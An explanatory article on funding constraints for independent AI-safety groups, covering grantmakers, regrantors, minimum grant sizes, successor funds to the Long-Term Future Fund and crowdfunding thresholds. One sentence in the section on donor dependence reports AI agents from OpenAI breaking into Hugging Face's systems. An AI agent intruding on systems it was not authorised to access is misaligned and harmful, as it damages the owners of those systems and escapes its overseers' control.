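# Funding constraints in independent AI-safety organisations: small grants, minimum thresholds and crowdfunding

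## How independent AI-safety work is paid for

AI safety is the field of research, training and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of this work is done in AI companies, government institutes and universities, which pay for it from their own budgets. Independent AI-safety organisations are separate from these institutions and few have anything to sell, so they depend on grants from foundations and funds, donations from individuals, and crowdfunding.

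"Independent" covers many kinds of groups, as well as individuals. Training programmes bring newcomers into the field. AI Safety Camp, for example, puts them into small teams that carry out a research project. Research groups include METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. Campaigners work on law and public opinion, and one campaign stopped a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation in the United States. Film-makers include the director of a documentary on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Other groups fund news coverage. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports on a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI-safety movement that pays for reporting on AI. Some recipients are individuals who live on a grant while they learn the field or plan a career in it.

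### How a gift reaches a project

The largest sums come from rich donors through foundations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the biggest funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, describes the work of grantmakers, the employees who decide where such money goes. They search for people worth backing as well as reading applications. They ask an applicant's former colleagues and outside experts for an opinion, because applicants have reason to overstate their own record. Then they decide whether the group may spend the money on anything it does or only on one project, and whether more will follow once it reaches a stated milestone. They rely mostly on rules of thumb, talks with colleagues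 and the results of similar grants, and use formal calculation only for narrower questions, such as how many people will come to a conference.

A pooled fund combines many donors' money and lets a few managers allocate it. A donor with $2,000 does not have to investigate forty projects, and an applicant can fill in one form instead of persuading hundreds of donors. A regrantor is a person who receives a budget from a donor or platform and makes grants from it at their own discretion. This allows someone who already knows an applicant's work to decide quickly on small grants.

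Many small projects have no charitable status of their own, which can stop foundations from funding them or donors from claiming tax relief. They can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money on their behalf and pays it out, usually for a percentage of the money.

### Three things called a threshold

People in the field use "threshold" for three largely unrelated things: a project's minimum funding, a funder's minimum grant size and a funder's funding bar.

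Minimum funding is the amount a public appeal must reach before the platform collects any pledges. If the appeal falls short, the pledges go back to the donors. The project chooses the minimum, normally setting it below its funding goal, which is the full amount the appeal asks for. After reaching the minimum, the project may keep raising money towards that goal.

A funder's minimum grant size is the smallest grant it will process. Checks, contracts and payments take staff time, and much of that time is the same for $15,000 as for $1.5 million. Some funders give a typical range instead of a fixed minimum. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI, offered around $10 million in total, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. This wording allows exceptions, but someone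 seeking $15,000 would reasonably apply elsewhere.

A funding bar is the minimum expected value per dollar that a funder requires of a proposal. In global health, 80,000 Hours explains, Coefficient's bar requires each dollar to help people over 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. By that standard, a $15,000 project has to do as much good as giving $30 million to people on that income. Coefficient does not use this multiplier for AI safety, where nobody has a convincing unit for expected value, so grantmakers there judge whether a proposal looks better than the others they could fund with the same money. The bar rises when many strong applications arrive and tends to fall when a lot of new money does, so the same proposal can fail one year and pass the next.

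A cheap project may offer excellent value per dollar and still be too small for all the funders whose standards it would meet. Its organisers might then try crowdfunding with a minimum of $15,000. Reaching that minimum would show that enough people were willing to pledge, but not that the project would meet a professional funder's standards.

### How much money there is

Philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026, according to the best guess in a guide by the charity 80,000 Hours. Most of the growth is recent, as donors gave only around $9 million in 2017. Coefficient is the charity's main funder and used to employ the guide's writer, which is a reason to be more sceptical of the guide's enthusiasm for grantmaking as a career than of its totals.

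Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August alone. 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, which Coefficient shared privately. That figure probably uses a wider definition of the field.

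Coefficient is by far the largest AI-safety grantmaker. It provided well over half of all AI-safety funding through 2024, according to an estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. Applicants therefore depend on the views of very few people. When Good Ventures, a Coefficient donor, stopped funding some of the causes Coefficient had supported, a grantmaker who still believed in them could not overrule it.

Single grants have grown along with the total. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit then about a month old, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient, the largest AI-safety grant Coefficient has ever made. Geoffrey Irving leads the organisation, which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring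 goes and how much computing power the work needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the sum at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when that company began as a nonprofit. The grant also nearly equals everything Coefficient committed to the same fields in 2024.

Other large grants followed in the same year. According to Coefficient Giving, its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Epoch's grant is more than double what it had received from Coefficient in the previous four years. A $15,000 request is less than a ten-thousandth of Resolution's grant.

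### Why small groups still run short

Foundations need grantmakers to review projects before funding them, and there are few grantmakers. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint on doing more. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, says in the 80,000 Hours guide that a new AI grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Muehlhauser expects that without the extra hire, "those millions will just sit in an account for another year".

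A grantmaker who moves $30 million over a working year of 2,000 hours grants $15,000 an hour. Spending an eight-hour day on a $15,000 proposal therefore means giving up about $120,000 of other grants. If unspent money had no other use, the small project would have to be worth eight times as much per dollar to justify the day. The foundation can grant that money later, so the real disadvantage is smaller, but it is still large enough that a sensible grantmaker at a very big funder will pass over many small proposals that are good value for money. 80,000 Hours notes that junior grantmakers at other funders may move only a few million dollars a year. At $3 million, a day's work corresponds to $12,000 of grants, so a $15,000 project is worth the day.

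Coefficient Giving has tried to get more out of each grantmaker's time. A typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient reports approving an initial $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It has been urging its strongest grantees to come back with bigger plans, and the time saved has not gone mainly to small applicants. It expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", in favour of its most important bets. Its call for new founders, *Project Tailwind* (2026), asks for "ambitious AI safety initiatives".

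Another explanation for unspent money is that good projects are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI-safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), agreed in a forum reply that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending, but added that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to start. If that still holds, additional grantmakers would soon run out of projects to fund, and some groups that blame a shortage of foundation staff did not meet the foundations' standards.

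The two explanations are hard to separate because a foundation learns how many good projects exist by having people look for them. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* argues that a new grantmaker can sometimes do the most good by being the first to seriously investigate something that seems vaguely promising. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges the risk of adverse selection, in which a proposal that still needs funding may be one that several funders have turned down for good reason. A later grantmaker cannot easily tell an overlooked project from a rejected one without repeating the investigation, which is the most expensive part of making a small grant.

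Slow funding decisions can prevent new organisations from forming. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Seed funding let them start a new organisation, and Brewer thinks a slower answer would probably have lost them. Small groups are less able to wait than most because their runway, the time they can keep operating on the money they have, is often only a matter of months.

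### The company listings

Much of the optimism about future funding depends on the share price of AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Before the listing, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

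Little of this can help a group that has to pay salaries this winter. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth some $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. Shareholders must approve the fund after the listing (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*). It might give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people whom AI has harmed.

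The projected $40 billion a year covers every cause, so AI safety would have to compete for a share. Large sums can go elsewhere. Coefficient, for example, has promised $4.5 billion over three years to the global-health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Still, even a small share would change the field. Three percent of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, somewhat more than the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Distributing that money would take more grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours estimates that even a doubling of 2026's giving would create demand for dozens of them. The listing may therefore worsen the staff shortage before it brings small groups more money. The effect on those groups will depend heavily on whether newly rich employees give directly, through pooled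 funds and regrantors, or through the large foundations.

Share prices can also fall. A week after the listing, Austin Chen, a co-founder of the crowdfunding and regranting platform Manifund, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One person who commented on a draft got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. These are guesses, but an 80% fall would cut the founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion. It would also reduce the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies at the same time. Chen suspects that the field's two best-known older donors, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are heavily invested in AI as well. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though Pollard reports that the couple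 moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient also has AI holdings, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a promise of part of the proceeds. A small group with four donors may think its income is well spread when all four depend on the same few shares.

One of Chen's commenters suggests that this may not matter much, since a crash would probably mean that dangerous AI was further off and safety funding less urgent. That may be true for the field as a whole, but it would not help a training programme that had already hired staff for the following year.

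The same dependence raises doubts about how independent these organisations are. Redwood Research was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs largely on Coefficient's money. Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan gives no evidence that a donor influenced Redwood's findings. But organisations that examine AI companies will have the most money when those companies prosper, and could lose it when a company is in financial trouble and has the strongest reason to cut corners.

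## Choosing where to ask for money

For nine years, many small AI-safety projects applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund whose part-time managers mostly worked in the field. EA Funds, the grantmaking project it belonged to, counts more than 820 grants from the fund, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. In 2026 the fund's managers decided to close it. A small group looking for money in December 2026 can still apply to several funders, but most offer either less than $50,000 or more than $200,000, and many get their money from the same few donors.

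### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the departing head's reasons for closing the fund. Other grantmakers now run large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and the fund's managers have other work they consider more valuable. The grants that most excited the departing head were often unusual ones, to individuals, companies or groups working close to politics. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds.

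About $3.7 million remained when the managers announced the closure. They planned to give roughly three-quarters of it to projects they chose themselves, many of which had already applied, and the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project can apply to the Transformative AI Fund at any time. EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000, few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million. The fund mainly supports technical safety and governance, and will support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for six grants of $150,000, or 23 of its predecessor's average size, so its capacity depends on how much more it raises. It cannot rely on its predecessor's reputation to raise this money, because Giving What We Can, a charity that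 advises donors, will not apply its assessment of the old fund to a new team with a different scope (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*).

The new fund does not promise a response time and warns that answers will be slow in its first months. Earlier figures are a poor guide to how long applicants will wait. Kran, a co-founder of the training and research group Apart Research, quoted a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, apparently for the Long-Term Future Fund. Kran assumed that many of those answers were quick rejections and asked for the figure applicants need, the median for successful applications.

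The other successor is Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the old fund's managers. It uses a method called the S-Process, in which evaluators rank the projects and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how heavily. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they pay $40,000 and $20,000 towards a $60,000 project. The Long-Term Future Fund expected the first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the funders. The first round's recommendations were due to be announced in October. Applications stay open, and rounds should follow about every three months. Individuals, companies, advocacy groups and organisations outside the United States can all apply without charitable status.

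### Regrantors and small rounds

Manifund gives its regrantors budgets that usually start at around $100,000. A team posts a proposal publicly, and any regrantor can fund some or all of it. Regrantors also approach people who have not applied. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund described typical grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and said the money could arrive within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. Finding a willing regrantor takes additional time.

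Grants tend to be near the bottom of that range. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, totalling $2.0 million. Half were for about $6,000 or less, and only ten reached $50,000. Several regrantors can fund the same project, and five together gave the research group Forethought $365,000. But only seven projects received $80,000 or more this way.

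Nobody is obliged to read a proposal on Manifund, as the Long-Term Future Fund noted in late 2024 while arguing for its own continued funding. It added that applicants there cannot share private information with a funder. By mid-2026, Manifund's regrantors had spent nearly all of the $2.1 million budget, and Manifund was raising money for the next programme. Applicants should check which regrantors have money left before writing to them.

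Other small grants are not always available. By mid-2026 Leo Gao, who works at an AI company, had made ten grants of $10,000, with Manifund handling the payments. Manifund also recommends Rapid Grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, for their speed.

The largest of the recent small-grant rounds came from grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects that need money. It offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, and three reviewers promised decisions by 28 July 2026. According to Manifund, which handled the payments, recipients had to publish quarterly updates and report any other funding they received during the round. The organisers set aside $100,000 as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on applications, which left enough for 18 grants of $50,000. They hoped to continue at about $1 million a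 month if the round went well, so a team asking in December would need to check whether another round is open.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises a yearly S-Process round, mostly with Jaan Tallinn's money. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, and its estimates have tended to be low. Its main 2024 round paid out $19.86 million against an estimate of $5 million to $15 million, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

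Applications for the fund's main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay by the end of the year. Anyone who applies now goes into the next round, which will take six to eight months once it starts. Non-profit applicants need charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, and by default recipients must release what they produce under open licences.

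A team that needs money quickly can use the same form to apply for a Speculation Grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. People whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust can approve these grants at any time, and most of the money arrives within a month of approval. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the application a place in the main evaluation. The fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. Applications without a Speculation Grant rarely reach evaluation, so this figure doesn't show how hard the grants are to get.

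Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can also ask for part of their money as a matching pledge. Suppose a team requests a baseline of $30,000 and one-to-one matching on $50,000 of outside donations. If the evaluators recommend $80,000, the team receives $30,000 outright and up to $50,000 more, dollar for dollar, as it raises money elsewhere. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the algorithm favours such requests because each pledged dollar is expected to bring in outside money.

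A matching pledge is most useful to a group that already has donors. The smallest payment is $10,000 in a quarter, so at one-to-one a group must raise $10,000 in three months before it can claim anything. At four-to-one it needs only $2,500, but the algorithm then adds less weight to the request. The group also has to document its donations. AI Safety Camp, which had a one-to-one pledge until March 2026, asked donors to email a receipt and agree that the fund could contact them.

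### Large foundations and public appeals

Coefficient Giving accepts applications through calls for proposals but finds most of its grants through its own research. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund described its AI-safety grants as mostly in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, and reported that most major funders had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rarely considered grants below $200,000, according to Manifund. So an $80,000 request is too large for most regrantors and too small for most foundations. The Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are the main places that might pay all of it.

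An organisation can make a public appeal for any amount without waiting for a funding round to open. On Manifund, it must reach its minimum funding, sign a grant agreement and get the platform's approval. It also has to find donors, which can be difficult even for a well-known group.

### Apart Research in 2025

Apart Research introduces people to AI safety through weekend research contests and part-time fellowships. Its money was due to run out in June 2025, and that month it was asking the public for $954,800 to pay eight staff and run its programmes for a year. It told donors that it had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months.

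In *why is apart research suddenly in dire need of funding* (2025), a member of Apart's team answered a donor who had asked on a forum how an established group had come to need money so urgently. Apart had counted on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had exceeded the goals of its previous grant. By Apart's account, the fund's grantmaker rated its application second-highest of all the applications they handled, but the fund refused because it was short of money and the request was too large. Apart gave this account while appealing for donations, but it is believable because the fund had given away about $4 million a year on average, and a year of Apart's budget would have taken nearly a quarter of that.

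Coefficient could easily have afforded the full amount. It had given Apart several smaller grants but had not supported its growth, and Apart's team felt they never had a proper chance to answer Coefficient's doubts. Apart could find money for specific research projects, but it depended mostly on Coefficient, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for general support of its training work, so one refusal was enough to put the organisation at risk.

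Apart Research's public appeal on Manifund worked mainly as an application to one regrantor, Richard Ngo, who gave $100,000 of the $135,000 it raised there. Other regrantors gave $15,000, and everyone else gave about $20,000. The appeal started slowly, and an early snapshot of the page shows $346 in pledges against minimum funding of $10,000. Apart had estimated that $120,000 would allow it to survive after cutting staff and all its programmes, and that three months of normal work would cost $238,700. It was also raising money outside Manifund, so $135,000 was not its whole income.

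One mistake that *why is apart research suddenly in dire need of funding* lists is expanding on the assumption that income would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024. Apart also regrets treating its earlier results as a forecast of what grantmakers would decide, and paying too little attention to funders' finances. The last mistake is the easiest for another group to correct, because a team that has a strong relationship with a fund can ask how much the fund has left to give and what its largest recent grant was.

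AISafety.com, an online directory of courses, jobs and funders, runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This pays for one full-time and one part-time salary, and more than 30 volunteers help with the rest of the work. A $10,000 donation would keep AISafety.com going for five weeks, whereas it would have lasted about four days at Apart's planned rate of spending.

The directory's funding is still insecure. The fund requires a new application for each round, changes its evaluators, and warns applicants that past support does not guarantee more. With one main source of income, AISafety.com spends little time on fundraising, but a single refusal could remove both salaries.

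### Many small sources or one large one

A common argument for seeking money from many sources is that it protects independence. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund argued that AI companies pay for much of the technical safety research and that people who hope to work at one may hesitate to criticise it. Funding from outside the companies lets researchers disagree with them in public. A group with several donors can also survive if one of them changes its mind, while a group that depends on Coefficient's money may not survive losing it.

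Small grants do not always come from people who are independent of AI companies. Manifund reports that many of its best regrantors have been employees of these companies, and it wants them to start paying part of their regranting budgets themselves. Public funds can also include company money. The UK's AI Security Institute says that £5.6 million of the £27 million in its research fund, the Alignment Project, came from OpenAI. A group that investigates AI companies should ask where a funder's money originates, whatever the size of the grant.

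Applying to several funders does not necessarily mean reaching several donors. Tallinn pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and also contributes to Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz supports both Coefficient and Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes twelve evaluators advising a single donor, Tallinn. Having several evaluators helps a small group because an idea that one dislikes may appeal to another, but it does not protect the group if Tallinn's wealth falls or his priorities change.

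Small funders are also more willing to pay for unusual projects. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious, when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Manifund selected this case from its best results, so it isn't evidence of how often such grants succeed. Funding unusual work also creates a legal burden for the funder, which was behind the Long-Term Future Fund's closure. A small team can reduce that burden by having a fiscal sponsor and a clear legal purpose before it applies.

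The objection I would take most seriously on behalf of a small team is the short runway.

A team that raises $80,000 through ten grants of $8,000, rather than one large grant, cannot offer anyone a six-month contract when the first grant arrives. It has to keep raising money while it does the work, and good people may leave for more secure jobs. Small grants suit a pilot, a trip or a few months of one person's time much better than a payroll. They can also lead to larger grants, but the team needs enough money to last until then.

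Public fundraising can reward popularity over merit. Reviewers who read one another's comments may follow whoever wrote first or is best known, and a team with many friends in the field starts ahead of a better team with none. Manifund counts it as an advantage that public praise from two regrantors probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But if the fund relied on that praise, its decision was not fully independent of the regrantors' judgement. Private grantmaking has a similar weakness, since foundations also ask people they know for references, but on a public platform outsiders can at least read the reasons and challenge them.

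Critics of small grants also worry about weak vetting, because a regrantor can decide alone. But regrantors may have more time for each dollar than professional grantmakers do. Manifund wants them to spend at least five hours a month on the work. A regrantor who spends five hours a month and has a budget of $100,000 a year grants about $1,700 for each hour of work, compared with about $15,000 for a grantmaker at Coefficient. Many regrantors also know the applicant's subject from their own jobs.

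Regrantors' personal ties to applicants are harder to defend. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund announcement pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Some regrantors disclose these ties, but disclosure does not help an applicant without such ties. That applicant would do better to apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which takes open applications and does not require an introduction.

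### What applying costs

Applying to each additional funder takes more hours of writing, and most applications fail. The blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme funded 42 (6.4%) of the 654 applications it received in 2025 (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). It rejected some good ideas because it lacked the money or could not evaluate them in enough depth. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applicants, or less than 7.5%.

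Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled this kind of competition in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019). In their model, researchers with ideas of differing value decide how much work to put into a proposal, and the funder supports the highest-ranked proposals. Extra work can lift one proposal above another without improving either project. Gross and Bergstrom found that the effort lost this way can be comparable to the total value of the research the programme funds, especially when it funds only a few proposals.

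A simplified example shows why. Suppose 654 equally good teams compete for 42 grants of $80,000. Each team's chance is worth about $5,140, so a team that values its time at $40 an hour could reasonably spend up to 128 hours on the application. If every team did that, their combined time would be worth $3.36 million, as much as the grants. Real teams differ in quality and many spend far less time, so the actual loss should be smaller. Some of the work is also useful anyway, because a team needs a plan and a budget whether or not it applies.

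Gross and Bergstrom suggest awarding some grants by lottery among good proposals, or funding people for their past results. Regranting resembles the second approach when a regrantor contacts someone whose work they already admire, since that person may hardly have to apply. This approach puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have few past results.

Funders can also ask for less at the start. UK AISI asked only its 101 shortlisted applicants for full proposals. If a first application takes 10 hours and a full proposal takes 60, 800 applicants would spend about 14,000 hours in total this way, compared with 48,000 if all of them wrote full proposals. Shared forms also save time by letting teams reuse an application. Applicants could import a Manifund proposal into the grantmaking.ai round with one click, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses one form for its fast grants, main round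 and matching pledges.

### A worked choice

A hypothetical team of two needs $80,000 by early March 2027 to pay both people for six months, about 2,000 hours of work in total at $40 an hour. The team has a written plan but no charitable status or large following. The figures below are assumptions, and the chances of a full grant are set around or below the success rates of the two competitions above. "Chance" means the chance that money arrives within three months.

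| Channel | Hours to apply | Likely wait | Chance | Amount if successful | Expected money per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons, reusing an application | 5 | 2–4 months | 5% | $80,000 | $800 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 15 | 6–14 weeks | 8% | $80,000 | $430 |
| Manifund regrantors | 15 | 1–6 weeks | 25% | $20,000 | $330 |
| Speculation Grant, including finding a fiscal sponsor | 20 | 4–12 weeks | 5% | $80,000 | $200 |
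| Coefficient Giving | 10 | 6 weeks or more | 1% | $80,000 | $80 |
| Public appeal | 40 | 4–8 weeks | 20% | $10,000 | $50 |

Applying to the first four channels takes 55 hours, worth $2,200, and brings in $19,400 on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. But the chance that at least one of the three possible full grants arrives in time is only about 17% if the three decisions are independent. The true chance is probably lower, because the funders overlap and may share the same doubts about the team. The 17% estimate also falls to about 10% if the Transformative AI Fund takes four months to answer.

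The team can improve its chance of having enough money to begin by making part of the project fundable on its own. If $20,000 would pay for a six-week first stage, a regrantor could cover it, and that chance rises to about 38%. The first stage has to produce something worthwhile by itself, because the rest of the money may never come.

I would write the Transformative AI Fund application first, then adapt it for Lightcone Commons and Manifund in the same week.

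The Speculation Grant is worth the extra work if a fiscal sponsor will accept the project quickly. The team should include the sponsor's fee in its request. Apart budgeted about 5% for its sponsor, which would be $4,000 here. Applying to Coefficient makes sense only if one of its calls for proposals fits the project.

The team should postpone the public appeal. At $50 an hour, it barely covers their time, and Apart, which has thousands of past participants, raised only about $20,000 on Manifund from people other than regrantors. A first pledge from a regrantor would considerably improve the appeal's chances. The two people should also agree now on a date in February when they will start looking for other work if they don't have at least $20,000.

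## Setting a minimum and a goal for a public appeal

A team making a public appeal has to choose its minimum and goal before anyone pledges. If the minimum is too low, the team may receive donors' money and still be unable to finish the project. If it is too high, the team may have to give up money that would have paid for something useful.

### How an appeal on Manifund works

Manifund describes its public appeals as "a Kickstarter for nonprofits". To start an appeal, the applicant posts a public proposal explaining how the team will spend the money, what it has done before, how the project might fail and how much it has raised in the past year. The applicant also sets a minimum, a goal and a closing date. For example, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, posted an appeal with a minimum of $20,000, a goal of $90,000 and a closing date of 6 March 2026 (Ellen, in *12th Edition of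 AI Safety Camp*).

The applicant then signs Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, which places more obligations on the recipient than on Manifund. Manifund can still decide not to pay after the applicant has signed. The recipient needs written consent to make a substantive change to the project and must return any unspent money at the end.

Donors can pledge until the closing date. They get their money back if the appeal misses its minimum or if Manifund's staff don't approve the project. In 2023 Manifund described this approval as a check that a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. Donors judge whether the project is a good use of money, though staff sometimes comment on merit too. When approving the appeal for the tenth edition of AI Safety Camp, Austin Chen praised the organisers for attracting many donors from the community instead of one established funder.

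After approval, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. The page for the camp's next edition was still open to donations after raising $45,115 of a $300,000 goal (Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*). People who donate after an appeal has reached its minimum are no longer protected by a refund, because the team already has enough pledges to be paid.

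Kickstarter campaigns have a single goal, which is also the minimum. According to Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?*, creators cannot change the goal or the deadline after launch, and backers can cancel their pledges until the campaign ends. Manifund has been more flexible about deadlines. Its staff once gave AI Safety Camp two extra weeks when the organisers feared they would have to cancel the programme. An extension can save a good project, but donors who expect one have less reason to pledge on time.

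### Why a project that everyone wants can fail

In economics, an assurance contract is a promise to contribute that binds only if total contributions reach a set sum, called the provision point. Suppose a project costs $15,000, the team sets that as its minimum, and ten donors would each pay up to $3,000 for the project to happen. Together the donors value the project at $30,000, twice its cost.

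If all ten pledge $1,500, none of them has a reason to change their pledge. A donor who pledged a dollar less would bring the total to $14,999 and get a refund, but would lose a project worth $3,000 to save $1,500. A donor who pledged more would pay more for the same project. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

Nobody pledging is also a Nash equilibrium. If nobody else pledges, a donor would have to offer the whole $15,000 to fund the project, which is five times what it is worth to them. Any smaller pledge would be refunded. The project can therefore fail even though all ten donors want it and each is acting sensibly.

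Many unequal outcomes are also stable, so the theory does not predict who will pay. For example, five donors might pledge $2,900 each and a sixth $500, while four pay nothing. This is stable because the appeal would fall short without all six pledges, and each contributor pays less than the project is worth to them.

A refund makes pledging less risky. Imagine a donor who is considering a $1,500 pledge and sees three possibilities:

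- There is a 30% chance that the pledge will be decisive, because the others will pledge at least $13,500 but less than $15,000. The donor then gets a $3,000 project for $1,500, a gain of $1,500.
- There is a 10% chance that the others will reach $15,000 by themselves. The donor then pays $1,500 for a project that would have happened anyway.
- There is a 60% chance that the appeal will fail with or without the pledge. With a refund, the donor loses nothing.

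On average, the pledge gains the donor $450 − $150 = $300. Without a refund, the 60% chance of failure would cost the donor another $900 on average, turning the gain into a $600 loss. With a refund, the donor should pledge if the pledge is more likely to be decisive than unnecessary, whereas without one it would need a better than 50% chance of being decisive.

Jason, a donor to the camp's 11th edition, relied on the refund in a similar way. Jason was puzzled that other donors were not keener to fund the programme, but offered $500 because Manifund would collect it only if others offered about 30 times as much. Jason explained on Ellen's page that their lack of enthusiasm would be less of a concern if that happened. This is reasonable as long as some of the other donors have examined the project themselves. If they are all relying on one another's judgement, the appeal can reach its minimum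 without anyone having checked the plan.

### Bagnoli and Lipman's result

Under certain assumptions, economists can rule out the outcome in which nobody pledges. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study a model in which people contribute any amount they like. The project goes ahead if the contributions cover its cost, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, and the project can't be carried out in part.

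Bagnoli and Lipman exclude choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as pledging more than the project is worth to the donor. They also exclude equilibria that would break down if people occasionally made mistakes. The remaining outcomes are exactly those in which no group could do better by making a separate arrangement, a set economists call the core. In the example with ten donors, the project goes ahead, contributions total exactly $15,000, and nobody pays more than $3,000.

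The outcome in which nobody pledges fails this test because of a delicate argument that would persuade few real donors to pledge. Suppose a donor expects the others to pledge nothing, except that each might very occasionally pledge just under $3,000 by mistake. If this donor also pledges just under $3,000, the pledge is decisive when five others make that mistake and unnecessary when six do. When mistakes are rare enough, five are so much more likely than six that pledging is the better choice.

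Real appeals also differ from the model because donors can only guess what a project is worth to others, they pledge over several weeks while watching the total, and money above the minimum usually pays for a larger version of the project. Organisers should not assume an appeal will succeed just because their supporters value the project at more than it costs.

### Paying donors if the appeal fails

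Most crowdfunding campaigns fail. The economist Alex Tabarrok and his co-authors argue that the ordinary assurance contract is part of the reason, because people base their contributions on what they expect others to give and so fail to coordinate (*Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*).

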